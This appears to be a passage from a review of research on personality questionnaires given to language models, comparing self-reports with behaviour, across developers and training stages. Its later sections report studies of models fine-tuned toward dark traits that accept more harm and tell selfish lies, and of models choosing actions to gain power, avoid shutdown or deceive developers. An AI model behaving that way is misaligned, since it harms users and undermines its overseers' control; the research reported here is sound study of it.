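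Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 on every scale. Contreras then gave each of the 25 models 20 ordinary user requests five times, which produced 2,500 responses. Three AI judges rated all of the responses, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows the correlations across the models, the reliability of the human ratings and, in the last column, the square root of that reliability.

| Scale | Self-report with human ratings | Self-report with AI judges | Human ratings with AI judges | Reliability of human ratings | Approximate ceiling |
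|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .69 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | .56 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | .79 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .71 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .56 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

The ceiling matters because random error in either measure weakens a correlation. If $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the questionnaire and the ratings, then

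$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Contreras estimated the reliability of the ratings, $r_{yy}$, by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves and checking whether the halves agreed. The questionnaire's reliability is close to 1, so it is the reliability of the ratings that limits how strong a correlation can appear. For deference, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of only about .56. The observed correlation of −.10 might therefore be partly due to raters who could hardly tell the models apart.

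Unreliable ratings can't explain the result for guardedness. The human ratings were more reliable for guardedness than for any other scale, and the AI judges largely agreed with them, so observers could see that some models were more cautious than others. The correlation between these ratings and the models' self-descriptions could have been as high as .79, but it was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while human raters judged it slightly more guarded than average.

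With twenty-five models, the correlation of −.14 is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about −.51 to +.27, and several of the models share a developer, so they aren't fully independent. The study can rule out a link as strong as the .49 that Johnson found among people, but not a weak one.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is about 71% of its ceiling, although the interval runs from −.18 to +.70. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (r = .12), so if it measures anything, it is probably how often people feel a model adds things they didn't ask for.

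Question format may contribute to the gap. Contreras used both rating items and short scenarios with four possible answers, and the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (r = −.07), even when the questions addressed the same tendency. Models may respond to surveys in a way that they don't respond elsewhere.

### Agreement with AI judges

Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with human ratings, so a researcher who had used only the AI judges would have concluded that the scale worked well.

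The judges are language models that developers trained to be helpful assistants. This training may lead a model to describe itself as having certain qualities, and a judge to rate those same qualities highly in the model's responses. Agreement between the self-descriptions and the ratings would then reflect a shared idea of a good assistant more than anything a user would notice. No judge rated models from its own developer, but this doesn't remove a bias that developers have in common. Adding more AI judges wouldn't remove it either if they all share it.

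Contreras checked whether length, formatting and exclamation marks explained the agreement. Adjusting for them raised the correlation to .67, so they don't explain it. He also checked whether all three measures could reflect one common quality. If they did, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, .53 × .59 ≈ .31. The observed .18 is lower, but the shortfall could be due to chance. The difference between .53 and .18 is only just significant (p = .04), without any correction for multiple tests. A shared bias is therefore plausible but not established. Even so, the possibility makes agreement with AI judges weak support for a questionnaire.

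AI judges can also measure something simpler than the quality they are supposed to rate. Their verbosity ratings correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for human raters. AI judges are more useful when researchers compare their ratings with human ratings of the same responses, as Yang and colleagues did.

### Calm answers and anxious decisions

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether low neuroticism scores predict behaviour. Their benchmark, ActTraitBench, contains 11 short scenarios based on experiments in psychology and economics. The respondent first gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how much extra to pay for something, and then explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 scores both together for one facet of a trait, and a statistical adjustment matches the scores to the spread of people's questionnaire scores. In a sample of 200 responses, 98.5%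 of GPT-5.4's scores were within one level of the human annotators' median.

The researchers kept only scenarios where people's decisions correlated with their own answers on the BFI-2. For the three facets of neuroticism (anxiety, depression and volatility) these correlations were between .30 and .33. These are the results for people and some of the 14 models:

| | Self-reported neuroticism | Neuroticism in decisions |
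|---|---|---|
| People | 2.82 | 2.89 |
| GLM-5 | 1.08 | 3.39 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.36 | 2.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.22 | 2.93 |
| GPT-4o | 2.55 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.00 | 2.49 |
| Mean of all 14 models | 2.16 | 3.18 |

Thirteen of the models, all but Qwen3-1.7B, reported less neuroticism than the average person but made decisions that scored as more neurotic than the average person's. Models that reported less neuroticism also didn't tend to make calmer decisions than the other models. In the published scores, the correlation between self-reported neuroticism and neuroticism in decisions is −.42, or −.20 without Qwen3-1.7B, and neither differs reliably from zero with so few models.

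Part of the gap between GLM-5's self-report and its decisions would appear in people too. The human averages are close together because they include both anxious and calm people. A person who reported being as calm as GLM-5 did would be about two standard deviations below the human mean. In the study's human sample, self-reports and decisions correlated between .38 and .56 across the five traits, so we would expect this person's decisions to be only about one standard deviation below average, or roughly 2 on the five-point scale. GLM-5's decisions scored 3.39, so imperfect measurement explains some of its gap but not most of it.

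A high decision score for neuroticism may not be a sign of anxiety in a model, though. The scenarios were designed for people, so a model may be predicting what an ordinary person would do. Its decisions would then show near-average neuroticism because many assistants attribute a normal amount of distress to a typical human. The scores for agreeableness fit this explanation. The models scored higher than people on self-reported agreeableness (4.12 compared with 3.59), but their decisions averaged 3.51, almost the same as the human average of 3.50. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario validated on people may not measure the same thing in a model. A better test would use scenarios about the model's own position, for example as an assistant that has just made a serious mistake.

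Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found a similar mismatch in replies to everyday requests. They used 104 real requests, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had completed questionnaires and rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. Their answers linked some replies to particular traits. The researchers then calculated how likely eight open models were to write each reply, which gave each model a personality profile that didn't rely on self-description or an AI judge.

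Two Big Five questionnaires ranked a model's five traits in much the same order, with an average correlation of .77. The ranking based on replies correlated with them at only .26 and .11. People's questionnaire profiles did predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods are related, at least in people. But each ranking covers only five traits, so the correlations for single models vary widely, from −.50 to .90 on the longer questionnaire. The rankings also compare traits only within a model, so they can't show whether its neuroticism is low by human standards.

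Song and colleagues suggest that questionnaire items make their purpose too obvious. When they rewrote the items to disguise the trait, the models' answers became less consistent. Everyday requests, such as one for advice about a difficult relative, rarely reveal the trait.

### Conduct that few studies measure

Studies of models carrying out tasks have far more data, but they mostly measure working style. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 records of AI agents doing tasks such as programming and research. They analysed a sample covering 80 models and found six stable traits, including how much a model plans and how energetic its language is. The absolute correlations between these traits and self-reported Big Five scores averaged only .11, close to the roughly .09 expected by chance with 80 models. But none of the six traits is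 close to distress, callousness or manipulation, so the result is weak evidence on whether low scores on neuroticism or dark traits predict behaviour.

Models describe their own behaviour somewhat more accurately when the question is about a specific habit. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models how they typically behave on 23 points, such as when they ask the user questions. The answers matched the models' most common behaviour on roughly half of these points.

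Equivalent evidence on dark traits is scarce. ActTraitBench includes compassion, but a low compassion score isn't the same as psychopathy, and none of the scenarios tests manipulation. Researchers could give models a goal that deception would help them reach, count how often each model deceives, and compare the counts with the models' Machiavellianism scores. Fine-tuned models like those in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* would add some high scores, but if the link between scores and deception depended on those models, it would show only that instilled traits carry over to behaviour.

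Ordinary assistants also vary little in their scores, which makes a link between scores and behaviour harder to find. The 14 models in ActTraitBench varied more in self-reported neuroticism than the seven older models that Bodroža and colleagues tested, but a study would still need around 65 such models to reliably detect a link as strong as Johnson's.

Detecting rare behaviour also requires large samples. Suppose every model manipulates users in one conversation out of 1,000. In a study like Contreras's, with 100 responses per model, about 90% of the models would show no manipulation. This would match their low Machiavellianism scores, but a model that manipulated users three times as often would also show none 74% of the time. Finding such differences would take thousands of conversations per model, or situations that give the model a strong reason to manipulate someone.

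## How profiles differ between developers and between models

Ordinary assistants differ so little in their scores that researchers struggle to link the scores to behaviour. People still talk about a Claude personality or a Grok personality, as if each developer's models had a character of their own. That way of talking combines three claims:

- Models differ from each other, and the differences reappear when researchers repeat the test.
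- Models from one developer resemble each other more than they resemble other developers' models.
- The resemblance comes from how that developer trains its models.

Differences between models are not necessarily evidence of differences between developers. Even if a study finds that one developer's models are alike, training may not be the cause.

### Nine models with recognisable profiles

The best recent evidence for repeatable differences comes from Shao and colleagues, who gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. The questionnaires produce 20 scores, covering the Big Five, moral values, thinking styles, sadistic impulses, readiness to excuse wrongdoing, willingness to harm a few people for the greater good, and support for hierarchy among social groups.

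The models differed significantly on 19 of the 20. The differences need not be large, though, because the analysis compares them with the variation between runs of the same model. The study's effect size is

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{model}}}{SS_{\text{model}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

where $SS_{\text{model}}$ is the variation between models and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation left over between runs. If one model scored 1.50 in every run and another scored 1.55, $SS_{\text{error}}$ would be zero and the effect size would be 1, its maximum, for a difference that no user would notice.

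A classifier trained on four runs of each model identified the model behind the fifth run about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When the researchers trained it on one language and tested it on the other, it was still right up to 78% of the time. Using only the pattern of unanswered items, it was right 67–78% of the time. But the classifier only had to recognise models it was trained on. To test whether models from the same developer have similar profiles, researchers could train it on Claude Haiku 4.5 and other companies' models, then check whether it attributes Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Anthropic.

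The study includes three pairs of models from the same developer, and some pairs had more similar profiles than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly identical profiles and were the closest pair of all. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were fairly similar. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite differed clearly in emotional stability, conscientiousness and readiness to excuse wrongdoing, among other scores.

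### Which low scores vary

Shao and colleagues list the 12 scores that differed most between models. Support for group dominance and opposition to equality differed the most, though both were low on average. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored highest on both and was involved in most of the largest contrasts. Emotional stability is near the end of the list, and sadistic impulse, one of the lowest scores in the shared profile, isn't on it.

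The low scores for harmful attitudes also rest on more complete data than the high scores for calm. The prompt told models to answer "N/A" if a statement had no stable equivalent in an AI. Models left over a quarter of the emotional-stability items unanswered, but less than 3.4% of the items on sadism, dominance, opposition to equality, harm for the greater good and excuses for wrongdoing.

Models declined to answer at different rates depending on the version as well as the developer. GPT-5.4 left 10.90% of items unanswered, and GPT-5.4-mini left 4.65%. The two Gemini models left 16.84% and 1.94% unanswered, while both Claude models left about 3%.

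### Chinese and English answers

All nine models left more items unanswered in English (17.16% overall) than in Chinese (9.48%). The gap was widest for Kimi-K2, which left 34.06% unanswered in English and 6.45% in Chinese.

Scores also changed with the language. In Chinese, models tended to score lower on emotional stability, agreeableness and fairness, and higher on loyalty, respect for authority and dominance. GPT-5.4's scores changed least. Missing answers could account for part of the drop in emotional stability. If a model answers "N/A" to a statement about mood swings in English but rates it 3 in Chinese, its Chinese average includes a middling answer that its English average leaves out, even if all its other answers are the same. At the level of individual items, the language effects were concentrated in a subset and varied by model.

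Language can also be confused with the developer's country. The three models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek-V3.2, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi-K2) left 26.37% of items unanswered on average, compared with 6.80% for the other six. Shao and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, which is reasonable with so few models. There are only 84 ways to pick three models out of nine, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/84, or about .012. Because the study corrects for testing 20 scores, at least five would have to reach that minimum for any to count as significant.

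### When model identity explains 3% of the variance

In a much larger study, *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least .92 between them. The researchers conclude that Big Five questionnaires don't capture meaningful differences between language models.

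This is compatible with the 84% success of the classifier. Suppose that a share $s$ of the variance in a single answer comes from stable differences between models, and that the rest is unrelated from one answer to the next. The reliability of an average over $k$ answers is then

$$R = \frac{ks}{1 + (k-1)s}$$

With $s = .03$, ten answers give a reliability of .24, 60 give .65 and 300 give .90. A researcher with enough answers could therefore tell the models apart, even though knowing which model is answering hardly helps to predict any one answer. How far this applies depends on what makes up the other 97%, because averaging removes chance variation but not, for example, a shift that affects a model's whole questionnaire whenever the prompt changes.

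Training could have had a large effect even if models differ little, because training them all toward the same calm manner would make them similar. Zierahn and colleagues' comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models suggested that training moved scores toward socially desirable traits. AI Psychometrics Lab similarly reports that, in its own repeated tests, current models converge on a shared profile with some deviations specific to each family.

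### A comparison of 31 models

EarthPilot also emphasises how similar the models are. It had 31 models from seven developers answer as themselves and as a typical human. It reports that all the models combine high openness with low dark traits, and that all of them rank power last on a questionnaire about values. They also rated the typical human 1.69 points more neurotic than themselves on a five-point scale.

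EarthPilot published this dataset itself, with its own paper, and mentions no peer review. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes the two main findings in *What do the AIs think of us?* but adds no data, so the post isn't independent confirmation.

A gap of 1.69 points is large. It equals .42 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the average self/human gap of .13 to .14 that Plisiecki and colleagues found for distress and related statements in 41 assistants. The two projects used different models and statements, and they presented the statements differently. Plisiecki and colleagues put each item in a separate conversation, whereas EarthPilot collected 129,720 answers in 4,324 requests, an average of 30 per request. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored lower on neuroticism when given many statements at once, so EarthPilot's batches may have widened the gap.

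EarthPilot's own figures for narcissism are also hard to reconcile with the claim that dark traits are low throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.29 on the SD3's narcissism scale, which is 2.8 standard deviations above the human mean in the norms that Bodroža and colleagues used. OpenAI's o1 and o3 scored 3.44, or 1.2 standard deviations above that mean. The claim may still hold for Machiavellianism and psychopathy in all 31 models.

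Narcissism also changed between versions of Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 2.00, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the human mean and 2.29 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. EarthPilot reports that this difference is larger than any it measured between developers. A single narcissism score for Gemini would therefore be badly wrong for at least one of the two versions.

Claude's scores moved less. Over six releases of Claude Opus, agreeableness fell from 5.00, the highest possible score, to 4.42, then rose to 4.64 in Claude Fable 5. EarthPilot concludes that there is no "Claude personality", because each release is fitted afresh. Shao and colleagues did find near-identical profiles in two Claude models, but both came from one generation.

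EarthPilot's descriptions of individual models should be read with some caution, because two of them contradict each other. EarthPilot reports that Claude Fable 5 scored below the average of the 31 models on honesty-humility, but in its gallery of models it describes Claude Fable 5 as the highest of all on that trait.

### Models from one developer at opposite ends

The shared response component separates some close relatives almost completely. The current version of the Pinocchio paper, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gives these scores:

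| Developer | Model | Score | Model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 1.42 | GPT-5.4-Pro | −10.34 | 11.76 |
| Google | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5.52 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | −7.54 | 13.06 |

The component accounts for 47.1% of the variance in 45 standardised questionnaire scores, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.471 \times 45} \approx 4.6$. If models' scores on the component are normally distributed, two models picked at random would differ by about 5.2 points on average. Each of these pairs differs by more than twice that. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that a model's developer doesn't determine its position.

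The same contrast appears on scale A, which measures how readily a model claims distress, loss of control and faults, and on scale B, which measures how readily it claims warmth and contentment. Plisiecki and colleagues published scores for 41 assistants, averaged over three wordings of the questionnaire. These are the ranges for some of the developers:

| Developer | Models | Scale A | Scale B |
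|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | .25–.34 | .67–.76 |
| OpenAI | 7 | .09–.46 | .48–.79 |
| Google | 6 | .09–.53 | .55–.86 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 4 | .17–.41 | .47–.64 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | .38–.44 | .71–.77 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 2 | .13–.40 | .55–.77 |
| Meta | 3 | .40–.44 | .75–.77 |
| Mistral | 3 | .44–.59 | .64–.76 |
| xAI (Grok) | 1 | .59 | .65 |

Scores on scale A range from .09 to .59 across all 41 models. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta each have models with similar scores, while Google's models cover almost the whole range. Grok 4.20 ties for the highest score, but one model is not enough to tell what is typical of its developer.

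By a standard calculation on the 41 published scores, the developer accounts for about 17% of the differences on scale A and 16% on scale B. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, because there are so few models per developer. Plisiecki and colleagues' estimates for 183 open-weight models are similar, at 9–13% for the organisation and 16–22% for the model series. Their sample mixes base models with assistants, which could hide some of the similarity among assistants from the same developer.

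Two models can also get the same low score while describing themselves quite differently. GPT-5.4-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Pro both scored .09 on scale A, but Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest B score of the 41 models, .86, while GPT-5.4-Pro had one of the lowest, .48. Both models rejected distress, but Gemini-2.5-Pro was much more willing to claim a warm, contented inner life. A neuroticism questionnaire alone might make them look equally calm. Disagreeing with everything doesn't explain GPT-5.4-Pro's scores, because a model that always chose the lowest answer would score .17 on both scales.

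It's unclear why these Pro models differ so much from related models. Training to reason at length before answering may be one cause. Among the 50 assistants in the original study, reasoning models tended to have lower A scores (r = −.40). A similar comparison among open-weight models found no effect, but only 15 of them counted as reasoning models. EarthPilot reports that the reasoning models o1 and o3 scored higher on narcissism than GPT-5, and suggests that their reasoning contains confident self-talk that affects their answers. But o1 and o3 are also older than GPT-5, so the difference could equally reflect changes in OpenAI's training.

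### Shifts within one developer's models

If a developer's training had a characteristic effect, post-training should move its models in the same direction. On scale B it does, but average scores rose in all 11 organisations that Plisiecki and colleagues studied, so the rise doesn't distinguish one developer from another. On scale A, the average rose in seven organisations and fell in four, which is about what chance would produce.

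The changes on scale A for individual models range from −.39 to +.41. Plisiecki and colleagues call these large swings specific to laboratories, but the two extremes are changes in single models, and one developer's models cover most of the range. These are the scores for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 generation:

| Size in billions of parameters | Base model | Assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | .18 | .52 | +.34 |
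| 2 | .32 | .49 | +.17 |
| 9 | .31 | .34 | +.03 |
| 35 | .47 | .08 | −.39 |

(The 4-billion-parameter assistant gave too few usable answers to score.)

Post-training raised willingness to claim distress less in larger Qwen3.5 models, and in the largest it lowered it steeply. A single average for Alibaba would hide this difference. The pattern matches the general link between size and low A scores in post-trained models, but it is based on only four pairs. The researchers also tested the two larger assistants through a hosted service and ran the two smaller ones themselves, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

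The Polish PLLuM models are better evidence that a developer can have a consistent effect. When their published scores from before and after post-training are matched by model name, A rises in every pair, though the amount varies from .03 to .41. The largest rise was in a 12-billion-parameter model, from .21 to .62.

Attributing a resemblance to training requires separating the effects of the developer's training from those of the base model. One way is to compare assistants from two developers who started from the same base. Llama-PLLuM-70B builds on Meta's Llama, and its assistants scored between .56 and .59 on scale A, while Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B assistant scored .44. This gap of at least .12 is only a hint that the later developer's training matters, because PLLuM's developers also altered the base model and the scores come from different versions of the questionnaire.

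### What developers say they train for

Anthropic states in its System Card for Claude Mythos Preview that post-training aimed to make the model an assistant that acts on the values in Claude's constitution, a published document describing how the company wants it to behave. Anthropic also directly tested how well the model follows the constitution. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. These documents describe intended behaviour, so a personality score that fits one is weak evidence that training toward it caused the score, particularly when other developers' models score similarly.

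Readers couldn't tell from the scores on scale A alone which developer had written a constitution. The four Claude models in the table above all scored below the average of .36, as one might expect of models trained to be steady. But Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.4-Pro and a model from Nvidia all scored .09, well below any Claude model.

Anthropic also calls Claude Mythos Preview the most "psychologically settled" model it has trained, based on interviews, behaviour and internal measurements of emotion concepts rather than a low neuroticism percentile. The model's system card notes some remaining concerns and has a section on distress when the model fails at tasks. A developer can therefore consider a model settled overall and still report behaviour that would count against a low neuroticism score. Anthropic adds that each model has its own overall character, which is a reason not to treat "Claude"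 as a single personality.

### Becoming more like an assistant

*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) found the same mixture of similarity and difference without using questionnaires. The researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits in a conversation without revealing which. A base model from another family then judged which trait the reply expressed. The study used about 10,000 such choices per model to rank 144 traits by preference. The method doesn't rely on models describing themselves, but it measures which character a model prefers to play when told to pick one.

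All nine models preferred traits such as "systematic" and "analytical", and ranked "foolish" and "sycophantic" among their bottom 15. They agreed most on their highest-ranked traits, fairly well on their lowest, and least on those in the middle, such as "poetic" and "playful". This pattern is partly a result of averaging, because a trait's average rank can be close to first or last only if nearly every model ranks it there. Still, the models' rankings correlated at .76 on average, so they did agree overall.

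The closest match was between two competing companies' models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, whose rankings correlated at .91. The correlation between GPT-5.1 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o was lower, at .83.

The comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 is also the study's only evidence of change across versions. "Structured" rose from 9th place to 1st and "patient" from 79th to 17th, while "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th. The later model is therefore more businesslike. Krishna and colleagues think that the two models probably share a base model, which would mean that the change came from later training. They relate it to OpenAI's own evaluations, published in its announcement of GPT-5, in which sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. They don't test whether the training that reduced sycophancy also lowered neuroticism or dark traits.

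Models from different developers could also end up with similar profiles without the developers copying each other's aims. Krishna and colleagues point to similar training texts, overlapping pools of human raters and similar safety requirements. Anthropic, for example, hires workers through outside data companies to choose between answers, and trains partly on text generated by other models. If several developers use the same raters, their assistants could become similarly even-tempered although each developer trains them differently.

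## What low scores can show about training methods

If several companies train their assistants in similar ways, it is hard to credit any one company's method with a low score. Suppose a developer trains its models to follow a list of principles, and the newest one scores near zero on psychopathy. The conclusion that this method trained psychopathy away depends on five claims:

1. The score stays about the same when researchers repeat the test.
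2. It reflects the content of the items, not a habit of agreeing or disagreeing.
3. Training lowered it, not the prompt or the format of the test.
4. Post-training lowered it, not the text the model read in pretraining.
5. The developer's own method lowered it, not assistant training in general.

If each claim were 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ likely.

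For capable models, it is easier to show that low scores are repeatable and reflect the content of the items than to show what caused them. Plisiecki and colleagues found that scale scores barely changed over several months. Response bias can't explain low neuroticism on balanced questionnaires, although it may exaggerate low Machiavellianism on the SD3. Claims about causes require comparisons between models that had different training.

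### Base models and their assistants

Han and colleagues made the most direct comparison of base models and assistants on a human questionnaire. They gave the Big Five Inventory to six small base models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, and to the assistants made from them. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and each answered every item 27 times. The assistants scored lower on neuroticism and higher on openness and agreeableness, with no significant difference in extraversion or conscientiousness.

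The researchers put the gaps at about 1 standard deviation for neuroticism, 1.5 for openness and half for agreeableness. These figures look like rounded coefficients from their logistic regression (−1.20, 1.48 and 0.74), which estimated from a model's scores whether it was a base model or an assistant. A coefficient of this kind gives the change in the log-odds of being an assistant when a score rises by one standard deviation. That isn't the same as the distance between the two groups. Suppose the groups are equally large, their scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and their means are $d$ standard deviations of the combined scores apart. A regression on that score alone would then give

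$$\beta = \frac{d}{1 - d^2/4}$$

By this formula, −1.20 corresponds to a gap of 0.94 standard deviations and 1.48 to a gap of 1.06. The conversion is approximate because the regression used six scores at once. The figure for neuroticism is sound, but the one for openness is probably too high. The standard deviations also appear to describe variation among the models' own scores, so an assistant one standard deviation below its base model is not necessarily one standard deviation below the average person.

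Yea-saying could explain part of the rise in openness. Plisiecki and colleagues' data suggest that post-training makes models agree more, by about .16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or .64 points on a five-point scale. On the Big Five Inventory, two of the ten openness items are reverse-keyed, compared with three of the eight neuroticism items, so an increase of that size would raise openness by about .38 points and neuroticism by .16. Because yea-saying would raise neuroticism, the fall in neuroticism must have another cause.

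Base models may score higher on neuroticism than assistants partly because they answer more haphazardly. A respondent who picks numbers at random averages 3 on every trait, which is close to the human mean for neuroticism. Han and colleagues found that the assistants' answers varied significantly less than the base models' on five of six measures, including neuroticism. Some of the fall in neuroticism scores could therefore come from answers becoming less haphazard, even if the base model had no anxious disposition for training to remove.

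Three of the six pairs also appear in Plisiecki and colleagues' study, and their scores on scale A, which measures willingness to claim distress and faults, don't show a consistent fall:

| Pair | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | .52 | .46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .53 | .68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | .48 | .48 |

Yea-saying, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, may have hidden a small fall on scale A, which also covers more than neuroticism. Even so, a lower neuroticism score on one questionnaire evidently doesn't mean that an assistant has become less willing to claim distress in general. Both studies also compare models that differ in how well they can answer a questionnaire, and Plisiecki and colleagues had to use a different answer format for base models.

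The shift toward socially desirable traits that Zierahn and colleagues found points to the same conclusion. They first checked whether the items in five questionnaires suit a language model, and only items adapted for language models passed. They then gave the models the questionnaire that did best, so unsuitable items, such as those about tidy offices and art galleries, are unlikely to explain the shift.

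There is reasonable evidence that post-training moves models' answers on the Big Five in the desirable direction, but Zierahn and colleagues conclude that the scores don't measure anything equivalent to human personality.

### Training on the answers to a questionnaire

An experiment can establish cause more firmly than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers decide what changes. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes an experiment on seven assistants: four from OpenAI, two versions of Google's Gemini Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers fine-tuned eight variants of each, 56 in all. Four of each assistant's variants were "dark", trained on answers that give the highest possible score for Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy or all three. The other four were "light", trained on the opposite answers to the same statements.

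The training sets were tiny, with 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism, 64 for psychopathy and about 140 in the combined set. For OpenAI's models, the researchers had to drop 20 of the psychopathy items because of the company's usage rules. They reworded some statements so that half the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", which makes it unlikely that the models just learned to agree.

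The researchers then tested the variants on the SD3 and on written dilemmas. In some dilemmas, harming someone would serve a greater good. In others, the harm was wrong both by its consequences and by ordinary moral rules. A separate task offered three chances to tell a lie that benefits the model at another player's expense. These are the averages for the original assistants and the dark variants:

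| | Original | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism on the SD3 | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 | 3.99 |
| Accepts harm that is wrong on both counts | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% | 44.3% |
| Accepts harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.44 |

Training on a few dozen questionnaire answers was enough to change both the scores and the choices. The choices are yes-or-no answers to written questions rather than ratings, so they are closer to another test than to conduct in real tasks. But they show that training a model on self-descriptions can affect more than how it describes itself.

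Inferring the training from a score is much harder. All four kinds of dark variant scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait their training targeted. The psychopathic variants, for example, averaged 3.96 for Machiavellianism and 3.58 for psychopathy, so someone who saw only these scores would guess the wrong training set. If low scores spread between traits in the same way, a low psychopathy score might come from training that discouraged boasting or manipulation and never dealt with callousness.

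The light variants resemble ordinary assistants more closely than the dark variants do. They averaged 1.89 over the three SD3 scales. The paper compares this with 2.73 for the original assistants, but that number is the same as their Machiavellianism score. Their three published scale scores average 2.51, so the drop is about 0.6 points, not 0.8, which is still considerable for so little training. The light variants' conduct would show whether training toward a low score makes a model behave better, but the figures on harm and lying in the paper's text are for the dark variants.

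### Text about AI in pretraining

Assistants may also score low because of what their base models read. Web text contains a great many descriptions of AI systems, some helpful and some murderous, and a model that has to answer as an AI could draw on them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining text about AI:

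- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
- The filtered model read the same kind of text without most of its discussion of AI. The filter caught 9.3% of the pretraining data.
- The third model read ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly.
- The fourth model read ordinary text plus a similar amount of synthetic documents in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well.

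All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 preference pairs. Before and after this, the researchers gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or deceive its developers. The table shows how often each model chose that action. The last column gives the results when a system prompt called the model a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

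| Pretraining text about AI | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, so the models might have learned particular answers. But the documents about good behaviour had much the same effect on 1,503 further questions that none of the documents covered. On those questions, the base model's rate was 6% after training on the documents about good behaviour, compared with 40% after training on ordinary text.

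Tice and colleagues also gave the models TRAIT, the personality test built from realistic situations. Among the base models, the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered one. However, a caption in the paper says that a model trained on documents about bad behaviour scored lowest, so the exact ranking is unclear. The filtered base model scored higher on the dark traits, closer to the 50% that random choice would give. The researchers suggest that it had learned little about how an AI is supposed to behave. This fits Lee and colleagues' earlier finding that base models score well below 50% on these traits without any post-training. Text about AI in the training data may partly explain those low scores.

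Post-training then removed most of the differences in the dark-trait scores. In this experiment at least, an assistant's post-training affected these scores more than the text about AI that its base model was trained on. This supports the claim that post-training causes the low scores.

Post-training made the models' dark-trait scores similar, but their choices in the scenarios still differed. The gap between the unfiltered model and the one trained on text about good behaviour was 36 points before post-training and 22 to 29 points afterwards, depending on the system prompt. With the same prompt, one model chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the other 9%. A researcher who compared only their personality scores would miss most of what pretraining had done.

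The effect of pretraining text is also hard to guess from its content. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining ended up making harmful choices at a lower rate than the unfiltered model. Other models, trained on such documents only near the end of pretraining, had higher final rates of 42% to 43% with the same prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training, but they have no firm explanation.

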